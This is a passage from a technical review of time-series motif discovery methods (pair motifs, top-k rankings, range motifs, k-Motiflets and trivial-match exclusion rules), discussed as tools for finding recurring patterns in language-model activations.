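All these figures are averages, and activations change at different rates in different parts of a text. Lubana and colleagues computed the similarity between each token's activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier, at many positions, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The similarities changed visibly with position and looked quite different from an artificial version in which each lag has the same average similarity everywhere. The number of directions the activations occupy also grew steadily with position. So the distance to a neighbouring window near the start of a text does not reliably predict the distance 1,000 tokens later.

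The rate of change also seems to depend on what the model is doing. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured the step size $\Delta_t = \|x_t - x_{t-1}\|$ at each layer while models wrote out solutions to problems. This is the quantity that determines how close a trivial match is. For whole vectors and plain Euclidean distance, the squared distance between a window and the next one is the sum of the squared steps,

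$$d^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_{t+i}^2,$$

where the first window starts at $t$.

In Qwen3-0.6B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, steps were larger in correct runs than in incorrect ones, mostly near the end and across many of the higher layers. The researchers also tested how well average step size predicts correctness in seven other models. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct run has a larger average step than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. On two sets of mathematics problems, the score was 0.67 to 0.82 for three larger Qwen3 models and 0.55 to 0.65 for two other reasoning models. It was 0.33 to 0.40 for two models not trained to reason at length, so their correct runs tended to have smaller steps.

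Neighbouring windows may therefore be further apart in a reasoning model's successful runs than in its failures. However, the measure does not divide by vector length, so larger steps could partly reflect longer vectors rather than sharper changes in direction. It also does not show whether the steps are large or small compared with the distance between unrelated activations. Vector length causes a problem for any plain distance on whole vectors, too. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that a few tokens, including the first token of every passage, have activations ten to a hundred times longer than the rest. A window that contains such a token is far from its neighbour, because the very long vector shifts by one position between them.

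### Which read-outs are smooth

For 32-token windows, the measurements and worked cases give roughly these values. Unrelated windows are at a distance of 8.

| Read-out | Autocorrelation at lag 1 | Distance to the next window |
|---|---|---|
| Feature strength, runs of 1.1 tokens | 0.04 | 7.8 |
| Feature strength, runs of 1.8 tokens | 0.42 | 6.1 |
| Whole vector, middle layer | about 0.44 | about 6.0 |
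| Position in a 12-token line | 0.54 | 5.4 |
| Position in a 30-token line | 0.81 | 3.5 |
| Feature strength, a single 10-token run | 0.85 | 3.1 |

For most one-number read-outs, and for projections on random directions and principal components, a window's neighbour is a worse match than the 5.2 that a chance match would reach. The exceptions are the count over long lines and the rare feature that stays active for about ten tokens. For whole vectors, chance matches are so poor that a neighbour at 6.0 is still the best match.

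Some read-outs are smooth by construction. The features that Bhalla and colleagues trained to stay similar at adjacent tokens are one example, and the predictable part of the activation in Lubana and colleagues' method is another. They scored how closely the pairwise similarities within each read-out match those within the slow and the fast half of the activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 for the slow half and 0.18 for the fast half. Ordinary sparse autoencoders scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so they lean towards the fast half, as their short runs would suggest. (The novel remainder is almost purely fast, which makes it one way of removing the slow part before a search.)

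For read-outs that change at an intermediate rate, window length can determine whether trivial matches matter. Among 4,000 windows of random numbers, the best chance correlation is about 0.92 for 8-step windows, 0.57 for 32-step windows and 0.30 for 128-step windows. A series with an autocorrelation of 0.42 at lag 1 therefore has few trivial best matches with 8-step windows, about the length of a phrase, but many with 128-step windows, about the length of a paragraph.

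## What do pair motifs and top-k motifs return?

The smallest possible motif is a pair, the two windows in a sequence with the smallest distance between them. In 2002 Lin and colleagues used the word "motif" for the window with the most matches. Mueen, Keogh and colleagues applied it to the closest pair instead in *Exact Discovery of Time Series Motifs* (2009), and both uses remain. Grabocka and colleagues complain about the ambiguity and call the closest pair a "pair-motif".

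In a smooth sequence the closest pair would be a window and its own neighbour, so the definition includes a minimum gap $w$ between the two. Write $d(i,j)$ for the distance between the windows that start at $i$ and $j$. A pair with $|i-j| \ge w$ is the pair motif if

$$d(i,j) \le d(a,b) \quad \text{for all } a, b \text{ with } |a-b| \ge w.$$

Mueen and colleagues illustrate the gap with a string of letters, searched for motifs of length four:

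`sjdbbnvfdfpqoeutyvnABABABmbzchslfkeruyousjdq`

ABAB occurs at positions 20 and 22, and the two copies share the middle AB. If the minimum gap is 1 or 2, this exact match is the motif. Mueen and colleagues set $w = 4$, which rules out any overlap, and the closest pair is then sjdb at the start and sjdq at the end, which agree in three letters out of four. (Slow change is not to blame for the match between the two ABABs, any more than in the alternating sequence of 1s and −1s described earlier.)

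### Finding the closest pair

The pair problem is well posed because every admissible pair of windows has a definite distance, so there is always a smallest one. A sequence with $N$ windows has $(N-w)(N-w+1)/2$ admissible pairs, which is about 7.9 million for 4,000 windows and a gap of 32. Unlike most definitions of motif sets, the pair problem doesn't require a threshold for how close two windows must be to count as a match.

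Pairs of windows can tie on distance, and *Motiflets* (Schäfer and Leser, 2022) reports that programs typically return tied pairs in order of appearance. This hardly matters for most measured series, but it could decide the result for a sparse autoencoder feature. A feature with many isolated activations has a great many pairs of windows at distance zero after z-normalising. The search would return the earliest of these pairs, and we would learn nothing about the network from it.

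The pair returned also depends on the window length, sometimes sharply. *Matrix Profile Goes MAD* (Linardi, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) searched an electrical recording of a feeding insect, the Asian citrus psyllid. With 10-second windows, the closest pair showed the insect probing for a leaf vein. With 12-second windows, it showed a simple repetitive sucking movement, so a search at that length alone could have missed the probing.

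Most early programs found the closest pair only approximately, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence length. Mueen and colleagues used the triangle inequality to make an exact search practical. If one window is at distance 3 from some reference window and another is at distance 10 from it, the two must be at least 7 apart. Once the search has found a pair closer than 7, it can skip comparing these two. On 100,000 random walks of 1,024 steps each, the search took 12.4 minutes, against an estimated 12.7 hours for comparing every pair in full.

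The matrix profile gives the same answer without skipping any pairs. With the minimum gap written in, its entry for window $i$ is

$$P_i = \min_{j:\,|i-j| \ge w} d(i,j),$$

and the smallest entry is therefore the smallest distance over all admissible pairs. It appears twice, like the two 0.38s in the earlier ten-number example, since each member of the closest pair must be the other's nearest neighbour.

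A search for the closest pair returns a pair even when no pattern recurs. In 4,000 steps of white noise with 32-step windows, the closest pair is typically about 4 apart, while the average window is 5.2 from its nearest neighbour. The closest pair's distance also shrinks as the sequence gets longer. When Mueen and colleagues added more data from brain recordings, the average distance between two windows stayed the same, the distance from a window to its nearest neighbour fell, and the distance between the closest pair fell much faster. So a pair motif in a long text can be closer than one in a short text and still be just as accidental. In a follow-up, *A disk-aware algorithm for time series motif discovery*, Mueen, Keogh and colleagues (2010) say that a meaningful motif should be significantly closer than expected in random data, but they leave aside how to test for this.

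### Meanings of "top-k"

One pair is rarely enough, so most programs return a ranked list, usually called "top-k motifs". There is much less agreement about what the list should contain.

The simplest version ranks all pairs by distance and takes the $k$ closest. Linardi and colleagues define the motif pairs of a given length this way, as does Mueen's *Exact Primitives for Time Series Data Mining* (2012).

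The 2009 definition was stricter. It defines the $k$-th motif using a set $S$ of exactly $k-1$ pairs, none of which may contain either window of the $k$-th pair. Every pair in $S$ must be at least as close as the $k$-th pair, and every pair outside $S$ at least as far apart. Taken literally, these conditions can leave gaps in the ranking. Suppose the three closest pairs are, in order, AB, AC and DE. AC cannot be the second motif because it reuses A. DE cannot be second either, because AC is closer and outside $S$. The sequence would then have a first and a third motif but no second. Presumably the definition was meant to skip AC and move DE up, so that no window appears twice in the list.

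*MOMENTI* (Ceccarello, Monaco and Silvestri, 2025) uses a still stricter definition, which requires that no two windows anywhere in the list be trivial matches of each other. The paper describes this as no motif overlapping another, but it counts two windows as a trivial match only if they start within half a window length of each other, so windows in the list can still share almost half their steps.

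*PANACHE* (Ranade, 2026) applies a similar half-window rule to the entries of the matrix profile instead of to pairs. It skips any entry that lies within half a window of one already accepted. Read literally, this rule lists the closest pair twice, because the pair's two windows are far apart and have equally low entries.

Some software uses "top-k motifs" in other senses. The Python library aeon computes a profile that can hold several top matches for each window, so the ranking is separate for each window. STUMPY's function for "top motifs" searches for sets, because it accepts a window only if it has a minimum number of matches within a maximum distance. The R package *tsmp* (2019) reports pairs but adds further windows that resemble each pair. The $k$ in "k-Motiflet" is the number of occurrences in a single set, so a 2-Motiflet is the pair motif.

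### How one pattern fills several places

These differences affect even simple cases. Suppose a stretch of $m + 9$ steps occurs twice in a sequence. Each copy contains ten windows of length $m$, which match the corresponding windows in the other copy. If the copies are exact, all ten pairs are at distance zero and take the first ten places in a plain ranking. Banning repeated windows removes none of these pairs, because they consist of twenty different windows, whereas banning overlap reduces them to one entry.

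A text that repeats a 41-token sentence is an example of this when windows are 32 tokens long. The activations would not be exact copies, since more text precedes the second occurrence, but the aligned windows would probably still be among the closest in the text. Longer repeats can yield several motifs even under the half-window rule. A quoted passage of 200 tokens contains 169 windows, and ten of them can start 17 tokens apart, so one quotation could fill a top-ten list under the definition in *MOMENTI*.

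In *Top k motif profiles are not distinct*, a question on the STUMPY discussion forum, GChims describes following the library's tutorial to extract the ten best pairs but not getting distinct motifs.

Patterns that occur more than twice cause a different problem. Suppose a pattern of exactly $m$ steps occurs four times, at A, B, C and D, with these distances between the copies:

| Pair | AB | AC | BD | CD | AD | BC |
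|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Suppose a pattern occurs four times in a sequence, at windows A, B, C and D, and A and B are the closest pair. A plain ranking lists all six pairs. If no window may appear twice, the list contains only AB followed by CD, because every other pair shares a window with AB. A reader would see two different motifs with two occurrences each, although the sequence has one motif with four. If the pattern occurred only at A, B and C, the list would contain AB and omit C, which would have no partner left.

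Here are the places that each version of the list gives to a single pattern:

| Version of the list | $m+9$ steps, two copies | $m$ steps, four copies | $m$ steps, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, ranked | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| No window twice | 10 | 2 | 1, and one copy lost |
| No overlap with earlier entries | 1 | 2 | 1, and one copy lost |

The counts include only windows that lie entirely inside the pattern and line up exactly. In a smooth sequence, pairs misaligned by a step or two are also close, and counting them would add many more entries to the first two rows.

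In the four-copy example, the matrix profile leaves out the pair CD because it stores only each window's nearest neighbour, which is B for A, A for B, A for C and B for D. Ceccarello and colleagues describe the usual way of reading a list of motifs off the profile, which is to take the lowest entry, then the next lowest that does not overlap it, and so on. After A and B, the next lowest entry is C's, at 1.2, and it points to A. A program that checks only C's position will accept AC and use A twice, while one that checks both windows will reject C, then D, and never find CD. To get CD, one has to search again with A and B removed, or store several neighbours for each window. Dau and Keogh's claim in *Matrix Profile V* (2017) that a finished profile gives all the top-k motifs "for free" therefore holds for the closest pair but not for CD.

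### Close pairs and common patterns

A more basic objection to pair motifs is that the closest pair may not belong to a frequent pattern. Bagnall and colleagues wanted to find regular use of appliances such as washing machines and ovens in electricity readings. They showed a simulated demand profile with three repeated shapes, where the closest pair came from the least frequent shape. Schäfer and Leser point out that real motifs rarely occur only twice. For example, every normal heartbeat in a recording resembles all the others. TSMD estimates that over 35% of published methods solve the pair problem, but says that most users instead want to find every occurrence of a pattern.

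Mueen and colleagues defended the closest pair in their 2010 paper as the core of motif discovery, because one can use it as a seed to find the other windows close to both of its members. This works if the seed belongs to the pattern one is looking for. In Bagnall and colleagues' example, the closest pair does not, so collecting windows around it will not find the other two shapes.

Dau and Keogh report what looks like the opposite problem, in which common patterns keep the search from returning rare ones. They searched a short electrocardiogram from a patient with heart failure. It contained fourteen normal beats and two ventricular contractions, which are abnormal beats that a cardiologist would notice at once. The two contractions were more alike than most pairs of normal beats. But the fourteen normal beats form 91 pairs, and one of those pairs was even more alike, so the search returned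 that pair instead.

This is a version of the birthday paradox, which Mueen and colleagues had already used to explain why the closest pair in a large dataset is so close. Among 23 people, the chance that someone else shares your birthday is about 6%, but the chance that at least two of them share a birthday is about 51%. If one treats the 91 normal pairs as independent, which is only roughly right, two contractions closer than 95% of those pairs would still have less than a 1% chance of ranking first. They would have to be closer than about 99.2% of them to have an even chance.

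A rare pattern's disadvantage grows quickly with the number of times a common pattern occurs. If a model processes the start of each list item in much the same way, a text with 100 list items contains 4,950 pairs of that pattern. A computation that the model performs only twice contributes one pair. For that pair to have an even chance of being the pair motif, it would have to be so close that any given list-item pair had only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being closer.

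Either problem can occur, depending on how alike the copies are. A common pattern has more copies, so two of them are more likely to match very closely, but a rare pattern can still supply the closest pair if its copies are nearly identical. Dau and Keogh give an example from another electrocardiogram, which begins with a sawtooth signal that the machine emits when it is switched on but detects no heartbeat. Because a machine generates the teeth, they are much more alike than any two heartbeats, and the closest pair came from the sawtooth. The search returned heartbeats only when they ignored the first 1,000 readings.

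In an activation sequence, text repeated word for word would probably behave like the calibration signal, and routine formatting would probably behave like the normal beats. Either could rank above a computation that the model reuses only twice, on different content.

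## What do range motifs and other motif sets return?

A ranked list of pairs can split a pattern that occurs four times into two entries. Motif sets are meant to put all the occurrences of a pattern into one entry, so their definitions need a rule for which windows belong together. Guerrini, Germain and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 methods in *Time Series Motif Discovery* and found that researchers agree the windows of a motif should be "fairly close" to each other, but define this in very different ways.

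Most definitions fix a radius $r$ and return the largest set of windows that fits it. The k-Motiflet, the newest of the main definitions, fixes the number of windows and returns the tightest set of that size.

A small example is enough to tell the definitions apart. Take three windows X, Y and Z, each at distance 2 from the other two, so that they form an equilateral triangle, and let $r = 1$. For z-normalised windows of 32 steps, a distance of 2 is a correlation of 0.94, so a reader would probably call these three occurrences of one pattern. (Some of the distances fall exactly on a limit. "Within" includes the limit here, although some of the papers use a strict inequality.)

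### Sets around a centre

The K-Motif of Lin and colleagues is the oldest definition. For every window $C$, count the non-trivial matches within $r$, which they write as $R$. The window with the highest count is the centre of the top motif, $C_1$, and its matches are the other members. Ties go to the window whose matches vary less. The centre of the $K$-th motif is the window with the highest count among those that satisfy

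$$d(C_K, C_i) > 2r \quad \text{for all } i < K.$$

In the triangle, no window is within 1 of another, so every count is zero and the top motif is a single corner with no repeats. The centres of later motifs must be more than $2r$ from that corner. The other two corners are exactly $2r$ away, so the search does not return them.

The $2r$ rule keeps any window from belonging to two motifs, but it also creates a shell around each centre, between $r$ and $2r$, where windows are too far away to join the motif and too close to be the centre of another. These windows can only join a later motif whose centre is within $r$ of them. In the earlier example of a pattern with four copies at distances between 1.0 and 1.7, a radius of 1.5 gives every copy exactly two matches. Whichever copy is chosen as the centre, the motif has three members and the fourth copy is in the shell.

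A centre does not have to be one of the windows. Grabocka and colleagues allow it to be any sequence of $m$ numbers, $c$, and look for the one that maximises

$$F(c) = \text{the number of windows } s_j \text{ with } \lVert c - s_j \rVert^2 < T.$$

Such a set is called a latent motif. The threshold $T$ applies to the squared distance, so the radius is $\sqrt{T}$. In the triangle, the midpoint of a side is at distance 1 from two corners, so the latent motif has two members. It cannot have three, because the point closest to all three corners is 1.15 from each.

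It is impossible to try every centre because there are infinitely many. The count $F$ cannot guide a gradual search either, because it stays constant until a window crosses the boundary and then jumps. Grabocka and colleagues therefore replace each window's contribution of 0 or 1 with $e^{-\alpha \lVert c - s_j \rVert^2 / T}$ and move the centre in small steps that increase the total. With $\alpha = 2$, a window at the centre contributes 1, one at half the radius 0.61 and one at the boundary 0.14. The search therefore favours tightly packed windows more than the original count does. It can also stop at a local maximum.

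The rule for keeping several latent motifs apart is weaker than the 2002 rule it is modelled on. It requires the squared distance between two centres to exceed $2T$, which puts them only $\sqrt{2}$ radii apart, so two latent motifs can share windows. The 2002 rule puts centres two radii apart, which would require a limit of $4T$ here.

A latent centre is also harder to interpret when the sequence comes from a neural network, because it is a kind of average that no token in the text produced. A researcher has to study the members instead.

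### Sets grown from the closest pair

Linardi, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Matrix Profile X*, start from the pair motif. If $a$ and $b$ are its two windows, the motif set is

$$S = \{x : d(x,a) < r \ \text{ or } \ d(x,b) < r\}.$$

The sets that the VALMOD program returns are called VALMOD sets. In the triangle, all three pairs tie, so the program starts from one of them, say X and Y. It includes both automatically, although they are 2 apart. Z is too far from either to join, so the set has two members.

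Two members of a K-Motif or a latent motif are at most $2r$ apart, because each is within $r$ of the centre. In a VALMOD set, one member can be near $a$ and another near $b$, on opposite sides, which gives

$$d(x,y) \le 2r + d(a,b).$$

Schäfer and Leser give the limit as $3r$, which is correct if the original pair is no more than $r$ apart. In the triangle, the pair is more than $r$ apart and the limit is $4r$. In practice, Linardi and colleagues adapt the radius to the data by setting $r$ to $D$ times the distance between the pair. The limit is then $(2 + 1/D)\,r$, which is at most $3r$ when $D$ is at least 1.

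This way of setting the radius would make it too small for activations that contain a near-exact repeat. If a text quotes the same sentence twice and the two windows are 0.1 apart, then $D = 3$ gives a radius of 0.3, which excludes looser occurrences of the same pattern. With isolated activations of a sparse autoencoder feature, the closest pair is often at distance zero, so the radius is also zero. Because the inequality is strict, even the original pair is then excluded.

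VALMOD repeats the procedure for the next closest pairs and removes each window from the search once it joins a set, so the sets don't overlap. However, a window goes to whichever pair comes first in the ranking, even if it is closer to a later one.

### Sets without a centre

A range motif, which Mueen and colleagues introduced in 2009, has no centre. Its members only have to be close to one another:

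$$d(x,y) \le 2r \quad \text{for all } x, y \in S.$$

All three corners of the triangle satisfy this at $r = 1$. A range motif can be at least as large as a latent motif with the same radius, because any two windows within $r$ of a common centre are within $2r$ of each other. A latent motif can be at least as large as a K-Motif, because a K-Motif's centre can also be the centre of a latent motif. VALMOD sets have no fixed place in this order, since their size depends on where the closest pair is.

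The table shows what each definition does with the triangle, and how large the radius has to be before it returns all three windows.

| Definition | Members must be | Greatest possible distance between members | Windows returned at $r = 1$ | Radius needed for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Motif | within $r$ of one window | $2r$ | 1 | 2 |
| Latent motif | within $r$ of any one sequence | $2r$ | 2 | 1.15 |
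| VALMOD set | within $r$ of either window of the closest pair | $3r$ if the pair is within $r$ | 2 | 2 |
| Range motif | within $2r$ of each other | $2r$ | 3 | 1 |

Noisy copies of a pattern tend to be equally far apart, as in the triangle example. Suppose each occurrence is the same underlying shape plus independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ at every step. Any two occurrences are then about $\sigma\sqrt{2m}$ apart, while each is about $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ from the underlying shape. If $d$ is the distance between two occurrences, the radius needed to collect them all is $0.5d$ for a range motif, at most about $0.71d$ for a latent motif, and $d$ for a K-Motif. A radius that works well for one definition can therefore be far too small for another. For example, a K-Motif search with $r = 0.9d$ would find almost no matches, even though the pattern recurs many times.

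The factor of 0.71 is a general limit. By Jung's theorem, any set of points at most $2r$ apart fits inside a ball of radius $\sqrt{2}\,r$, so increasing the radius by 41% always lets the latent definition include every window in a given range motif.

### Two readings of the 2009 definition

Mueen and colleagues describe a range motif as "the maximal set" of series within $2r$ of each other, and add a formula. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the whole collection, $S$ must satisfy

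$$d(T_x, T_y) \le 2r \ \text{ for } T_x, T_y \in S, \qquad d(T_d, T_y) > 2r \ \text{ for } T_d \in \mathcal{D} - S.$$

The second condition is about outsiders, $T_d$. It does not reintroduce $T_y$, which presumably still stands for every member of $S$, as in the first condition. On this reading, every outsider must be farther than $2r$ from every member, so a range motif must be isolated from the rest of the data.

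Isolated sets cannot overlap. If two of them shared a window, every member of one would be within $2r$ of that window and would have to belong to the other set too. But the data may not contain any isolated sets. For example, if we add a fourth window W to the triangle, at distance 1.5 from Z and more than 2 from X and Y, there is no longer a range motif. The triangle is not isolated because W is too close to Z, and the pair of W and Z is not isolated because X and Y are too close to Z.

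In a smooth sequence this would happen all the time. Each member has a neighbour one step away that is well within $2r$ of it. If the set cannot include overlapping windows, that neighbour counts as an outsider, and no set is isolated. One would have to exempt trivial matches from the second condition, which the formula does not do. (Mueen and colleagues wrote it for a collection of separate series and then extended it to the windows of a single one.)

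The other reading is that $S$ is maximal if nothing can be added to it, so every outsider is farther than $2r$ from at least one member. Mueen and colleagues adopted this reading in their 2010 paper, replacing the condition on outsiders with the words "S is maximal". With W added, this reading gives two range motifs, XYZ and ZW, which share Z.

Sets of this kind always exist, but there can be a huge number of them. For example, adding each of ten unrelated small distortions to a pattern, and subtracting each from it, gives 20 windows in ten opposite pairs. If opposite windows are 2 apart, any other two windows are 1.41 apart. With $r = 0.75$, windows in the same set can be at most 1.5 apart, so a set can contain any of the windows except two opposites. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to choose one window from each pair, and each choice gives a range motif of ten windows to which no other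 window can be added.

Schäfer and Leser avoid most of the difficulty by defining the top range motif as the largest set of windows within $2r$ of each other. With W added, the largest set is XYZ. This definition does not single out one of the 1,024 sets, which are all the same size, but such ties should be uncommon in real data. It is probably the most useful version for activations, where patterns are unlikely to be isolated. The isolated version would suit someone who wants to know whether a pattern is clearly separate from everything else in the sequence. The isolated version is also closer to how Mueen and colleagues picture a range motif, as a dense region or "bump" in the space of windows. The review by Guerrini and colleagues and its companion site TSMD both repeat the phrase "the maximal set" without specifying which reading applies.

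### Fixing the number of occurrences

Schäfer and Leser's k-Motiflet has no radius. They define the extent of a set as the largest distance between any two of its members,

$$\text{extent}(S) = \max_{x, y \in S} d(x,y),$$

and the k-Motiflet is the set of exactly $k$ non-overlapping windows with the smallest extent. The 3-Motiflet of the triangle contains all three corners and has extent 2.

A k-Motiflet is a range motif whose radius is as small as possible for its size. If $EF(k)$ is the extent of the k-Motiflet, the number of windows in the largest range motif at radius $r$ is the largest $k$ for which $EF(k) \le 2r$. Computing the k-Motiflets for $k = 2, 3, 4$ and so on therefore gives the largest range motif at every radius, apart from ties. The best argument for searching by $k$ is that it has only a few dozen plausible values, while there are infinitely many radii to try.

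Schäfer and Leser also argue that $k$ is easier to guess, because nobody has an intuition for a z-normalised distance. This is somewhat overstated, since the earlier formula turns the distance into a correlation. Windows of $m$ steps that are at most $2r$ apart have a correlation of at least

$$1 - \frac{2r^2}{m}.$$

For 32-step windows, a radius of 1 requires a correlation of 0.94, a radius of 2 requires 0.75 and a radius of 3 requires only 0.44. By the same formula, a radius of 2 requires 0.94 for 128-step windows, so the radius has to change with the window length to keep the same requirement.

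One rarely knows in advance how well the occurrences of a pattern correlate. In activations, this would depend on the layer, the read-out and how much the surrounding text varies. The number of occurrences is sometimes easier to estimate, because one can count features of the text. If a document has 30 line breaks, $k = 30$ is a sensible setting when searching for whatever the model does at line breaks. Counting doesn't help find a computation that nobody has thought of yet, because one doesn't know which features to count.

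If the radius is too small, the search breaks up a pattern or misses it, and if the radius is too large, unrelated windows join the set. When Schäfer and Leser changed the radius by 10% in a test on a pop song, the sets found by other methods changed drastically. If $k$ is too small, the search returns only some of the occurrences, and it hardly matters which. If $k$ is too large, the search fills the set with windows that don't belong, because it must return $k$ windows even from white noise.

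### Which patterns stay hidden

Each parameter also has what Schäfer and Leser call a blind spot. For a given $k$, the search returns only the tightest set of that size and misses looser patterns with just as many occurrences. For a given radius, it returns only the largest set, so it misses smaller sets even if their members are almost identical.

Both effects appear in Schäfer and Leser's main example, an electrocardiogram that starts with six calibration signals followed by 16 heartbeats. The calibration signals are much more alike than the heartbeats are. With $k = 6$, the search returns only the calibration signals, and with a radius large enough for the heartbeats, it returns only the heartbeats.

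Trying several values of $k$ finds both patterns here, because one is tighter and the other more frequent. It would miss a pattern that is both looser and rarer than another. Suppose one pattern occurs eight times and another occurs six times, less exactly. For any $k$ up to 8, the tightest set comes from the first pattern, and for larger $k$ the set must include windows from outside that pattern. Varying the radius fails too, because it can only produce the same sets. In an activation sequence, routine formatting could hide a rarely reused computation in this way.

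Asking for more than one set reduces this problem. The 2002 definition already does this by continuing with a second and third motif at a safe distance from the first, so at a given radius it misses less than Schäfer and Leser's description suggests. For k-Motiflets, one could remove the windows found and search again. *MotiPlus and MotiSet* (Feremans, Schäfer and Meert, 2025) addresses the problem of finding the best collection of several motiflets.

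### The elbow plot

To choose $k$ from the data, Schäfer and Leser plot the extent $EF(k)$ against $k$. The curve never falls, because removing any window from the best set of $k + 1$ leaves a set of $k$ with the same extent or a smaller one. It stays nearly flat while there are more occurrences of the same pattern to add, and rises sharply when they run out. The last value of $k$ before a sharp rise, called an elbow, is a good candidate for the number of occurrences. The plot for the electrocardiogram has elbows at 6 and 16, which match its 6 calibration signals and 16 heartbeats.

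Their program reports an elbow at $k$ if the next rise is much larger than the last one:

$$\frac{EF(k+1) - EF(k) + \epsilon}{EF(k) - EF(k-1) + \epsilon} > \alpha.$$

The default for $\alpha$ is 5, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For the pattern with four copies, the extents are 1.0 for two windows, 1.6 for three and 1.7 for four, so the rise from $k = 3$ to $k = 4$ is 0.1. If the best set of five has an extent of 4.0, the next rise is 2.3. The ratio of the second rise to the first is about 23, so the program reports an elbow at 4, and all four copies are in one set.

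The rule has two weaknesses for activations. The curve starts at $k = 2$ and the rule compares two successive rises, so the smallest set it can select has three windows, and it can never report a computation that occurs only twice. For a sparse autoencoder feature with many isolated activations, the extent stays at zero until there are no more identical windows to add, and the first rise from zero then gives an enormous ratio. The elbow would reflect the number of isolated activations and would not help identify a longer pattern.

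The ratio can also be large when both rises are tiny. Extents of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.07 give a ratio of 6, which passes the test although the curve is practically straight. Schäfer and Leser report that this happens with random walks, where their program finds "elbows" at small irregularities in an almost straight line. They say the method assumes that the data contain motif sets. An elbow therefore isn't evidence that an activation sequence has any recurring pattern, and one should check the size of the rise before trusting the elbow.

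The same curve can help choose the window length. A good length should give long flat stretches, so Schäfer and Leser rescale the curve for each length to run from 0 to 1, divide the area under it by the number of elbows, and take the length with the lowest score. For the electrocardiogram, the minimum was at 0.8 to 1 second, about the length of one heartbeat. *Discovering Leitmotifs in Multidimensional Time Series* (2024) extends the approach to series with several values per step, such as sequences of activation vectors. It reports every length at which the score has a local minimum, so that patterns of different lengths can appear. For the film music *The Shire*, where the theme occurs four times, the curve had its elbow at 4.

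### What it costs to find the sets

A K-Motif search compares every window with every other, as a search for the closest pair does, and takes very little time on a few thousand tokens. Growing a VALMOD set from a pair already found adds almost no time. Each step of a latent search takes less time because it compares only the current centres with all the windows, but the search needs many steps and may not find the best centre.

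Range motifs are harder to find. Mueen and colleagues' 2010 paper gives a method that starts from the closest pair. If that pair is more than $2r$ apart, there is no range motif. Otherwise, one collects all windows within $2r$ of both members and "trivially" reduces the collection to the right set.

The recipe misses every range motif that does not contain the closest pair, as does any search that uses that pair as a seed. Reducing the collected windows to a range motif also isn't trivial, because two of them can be almost $4r$ apart, and finding the largest group within $2r$ of each other is the original problem on a smaller scale. If one draws a line between any two windows within $2r$ of each other, the task is to find the largest group in which every window is connected to every other. This is the maximum clique problem, and no known method is fast for every network of connections. As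 of Schäfer and Leser's 2022 paper, nobody had published a program for range motifs.

Their exact search for k-Motiflets has the same difficulty. On a series of 10,000 steps, it took 4 seconds for $k = 7$, 5.7 minutes for $k = 8$ and almost 12 days for $k = 9$. They therefore recommend an approximate method. It groups each window with its $k - 1$ nearest non-overlapping neighbours and computes the extent of each group. It then returns the group with the smallest extent. This method took about 5 seconds for $k = 30$.

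Schäfer and Leser show that the extent of the approximate set is at most twice the smallest possible. If the best set has extent $e$, then any window in it is within $e$ of the set's other $k - 1$ members, so its $k - 1$ nearest neighbours must also be within $e$. Any two of those neighbours are then at most $2e$ apart. The worst case occurs when every member of the best set has slightly closer neighbours in opposite directions, and the method picks those instead.

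In practice the loss is much smaller. In Schäfer and Leser's tests with up to nine occurrences, the approximate extent was at most about 12% larger than the exact one. The two methods mostly differed when $k$ was smaller than the actual number of occurrences and they chose different subsets, which does little harm.

The short proof does not account for overlap. The method picks neighbours in order of distance and skips any that overlap with one it has already picked. A pick that lies between two members of the best set can overlap with both and rule them out. The window may then have fewer than $k - 1$ usable neighbours within $e$, in which case the factor of two no longer follows. How often this happens depends on how much overlap the search allows.

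## How can overlapping matches be excluded?

A motif search can overcount by matching a window with its own neighbours, counting one distant repeat at several offsets, or listing one pattern as several motifs. Researchers have proposed many rules against overlapping matches, but most prevent only part of this overcounting.

### The excursion rule

Lin and colleagues gave the first formal rule in 2002. Let $C$ be a window that starts at $p$, and let $M$ be a window that starts at $q$ and matches it, so that $d(C, M) \le R$. Then $M$ is a trivial match to $C$ if $p = q$, or if no window $M'$ starting strictly between $p$ and $q$ satisfies

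$$d(C, M') > R.$$

In other words, as a window slides away from $C$, its distance from $C$ has to rise above $R$ at least once before any match can count. The data determine the width of the excluded zone, so nobody has to choose it. The two earlier example sequences both had an autocorrelation of 0.99 at lag 1, but with 32-step windows, plain Euclidean distance and $R = 2$, a typical window leaves the radius after 3 steps in the sequence of smooth bumps and after 7 steps in the one that wanders slowly.

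The table applies the rule to one window $C$ with $R = 2$, using invented distances. The sequence contains one genuine repeat of $C$, about 61 steps away.

| Lag from $C$ | Distance from $C$ | Does it count as a match? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | No, trivial |
| 2 | 1.5 | No, trivial |
| 3 | 2.3 | No, too far away |
| 4 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 5 to 59 | above 2 | No, too far away |
| 60 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 61 | 0.9 | Yes |
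| 62 | 1.4 | Yes |

The count is four, although the pattern recurs once. The window at lag 4 shares 28 of its 32 steps with $C$ and is close to it for the same reason as the windows at lags 1 and 2. It counts only because the window at lag 3 is slightly outside the radius. This is likely in jagged sequences, where the distance does not rise steadily with the lag and can stay near $R$ for several steps.

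The windows at lags 60, 61 and 62 capture the same repeat. All three count as non-trivial matches, because many windows between them and $C$ are far from $C$. Likewise, Lin and colleagues' basic search program compares each window in turn with $C$ and adds one to the count for every non-trivial match, without checking whether it has just counted the adjacent window.

The rule can also label a match trivial for one window of a pair but not for the other. Suppose three windows start at consecutive steps and $R = 1$. The first and second are 1.2 apart, the second and third 0.8, and the first and third 0.9. For the first window, the third is a genuine match because the second window, which lies between them, is more than 1 away from the first. For the third window, the first is a trivial match because the second window is only 0.8 away from the third. The pair therefore adds only to the first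 window's count.

The rule can also be too strict. On a steady climb, all windows have the same shape after z-normalising, so the distance between them never rises above $R$ and the rule excludes every match, however far apart the windows are.

### Fixed zones

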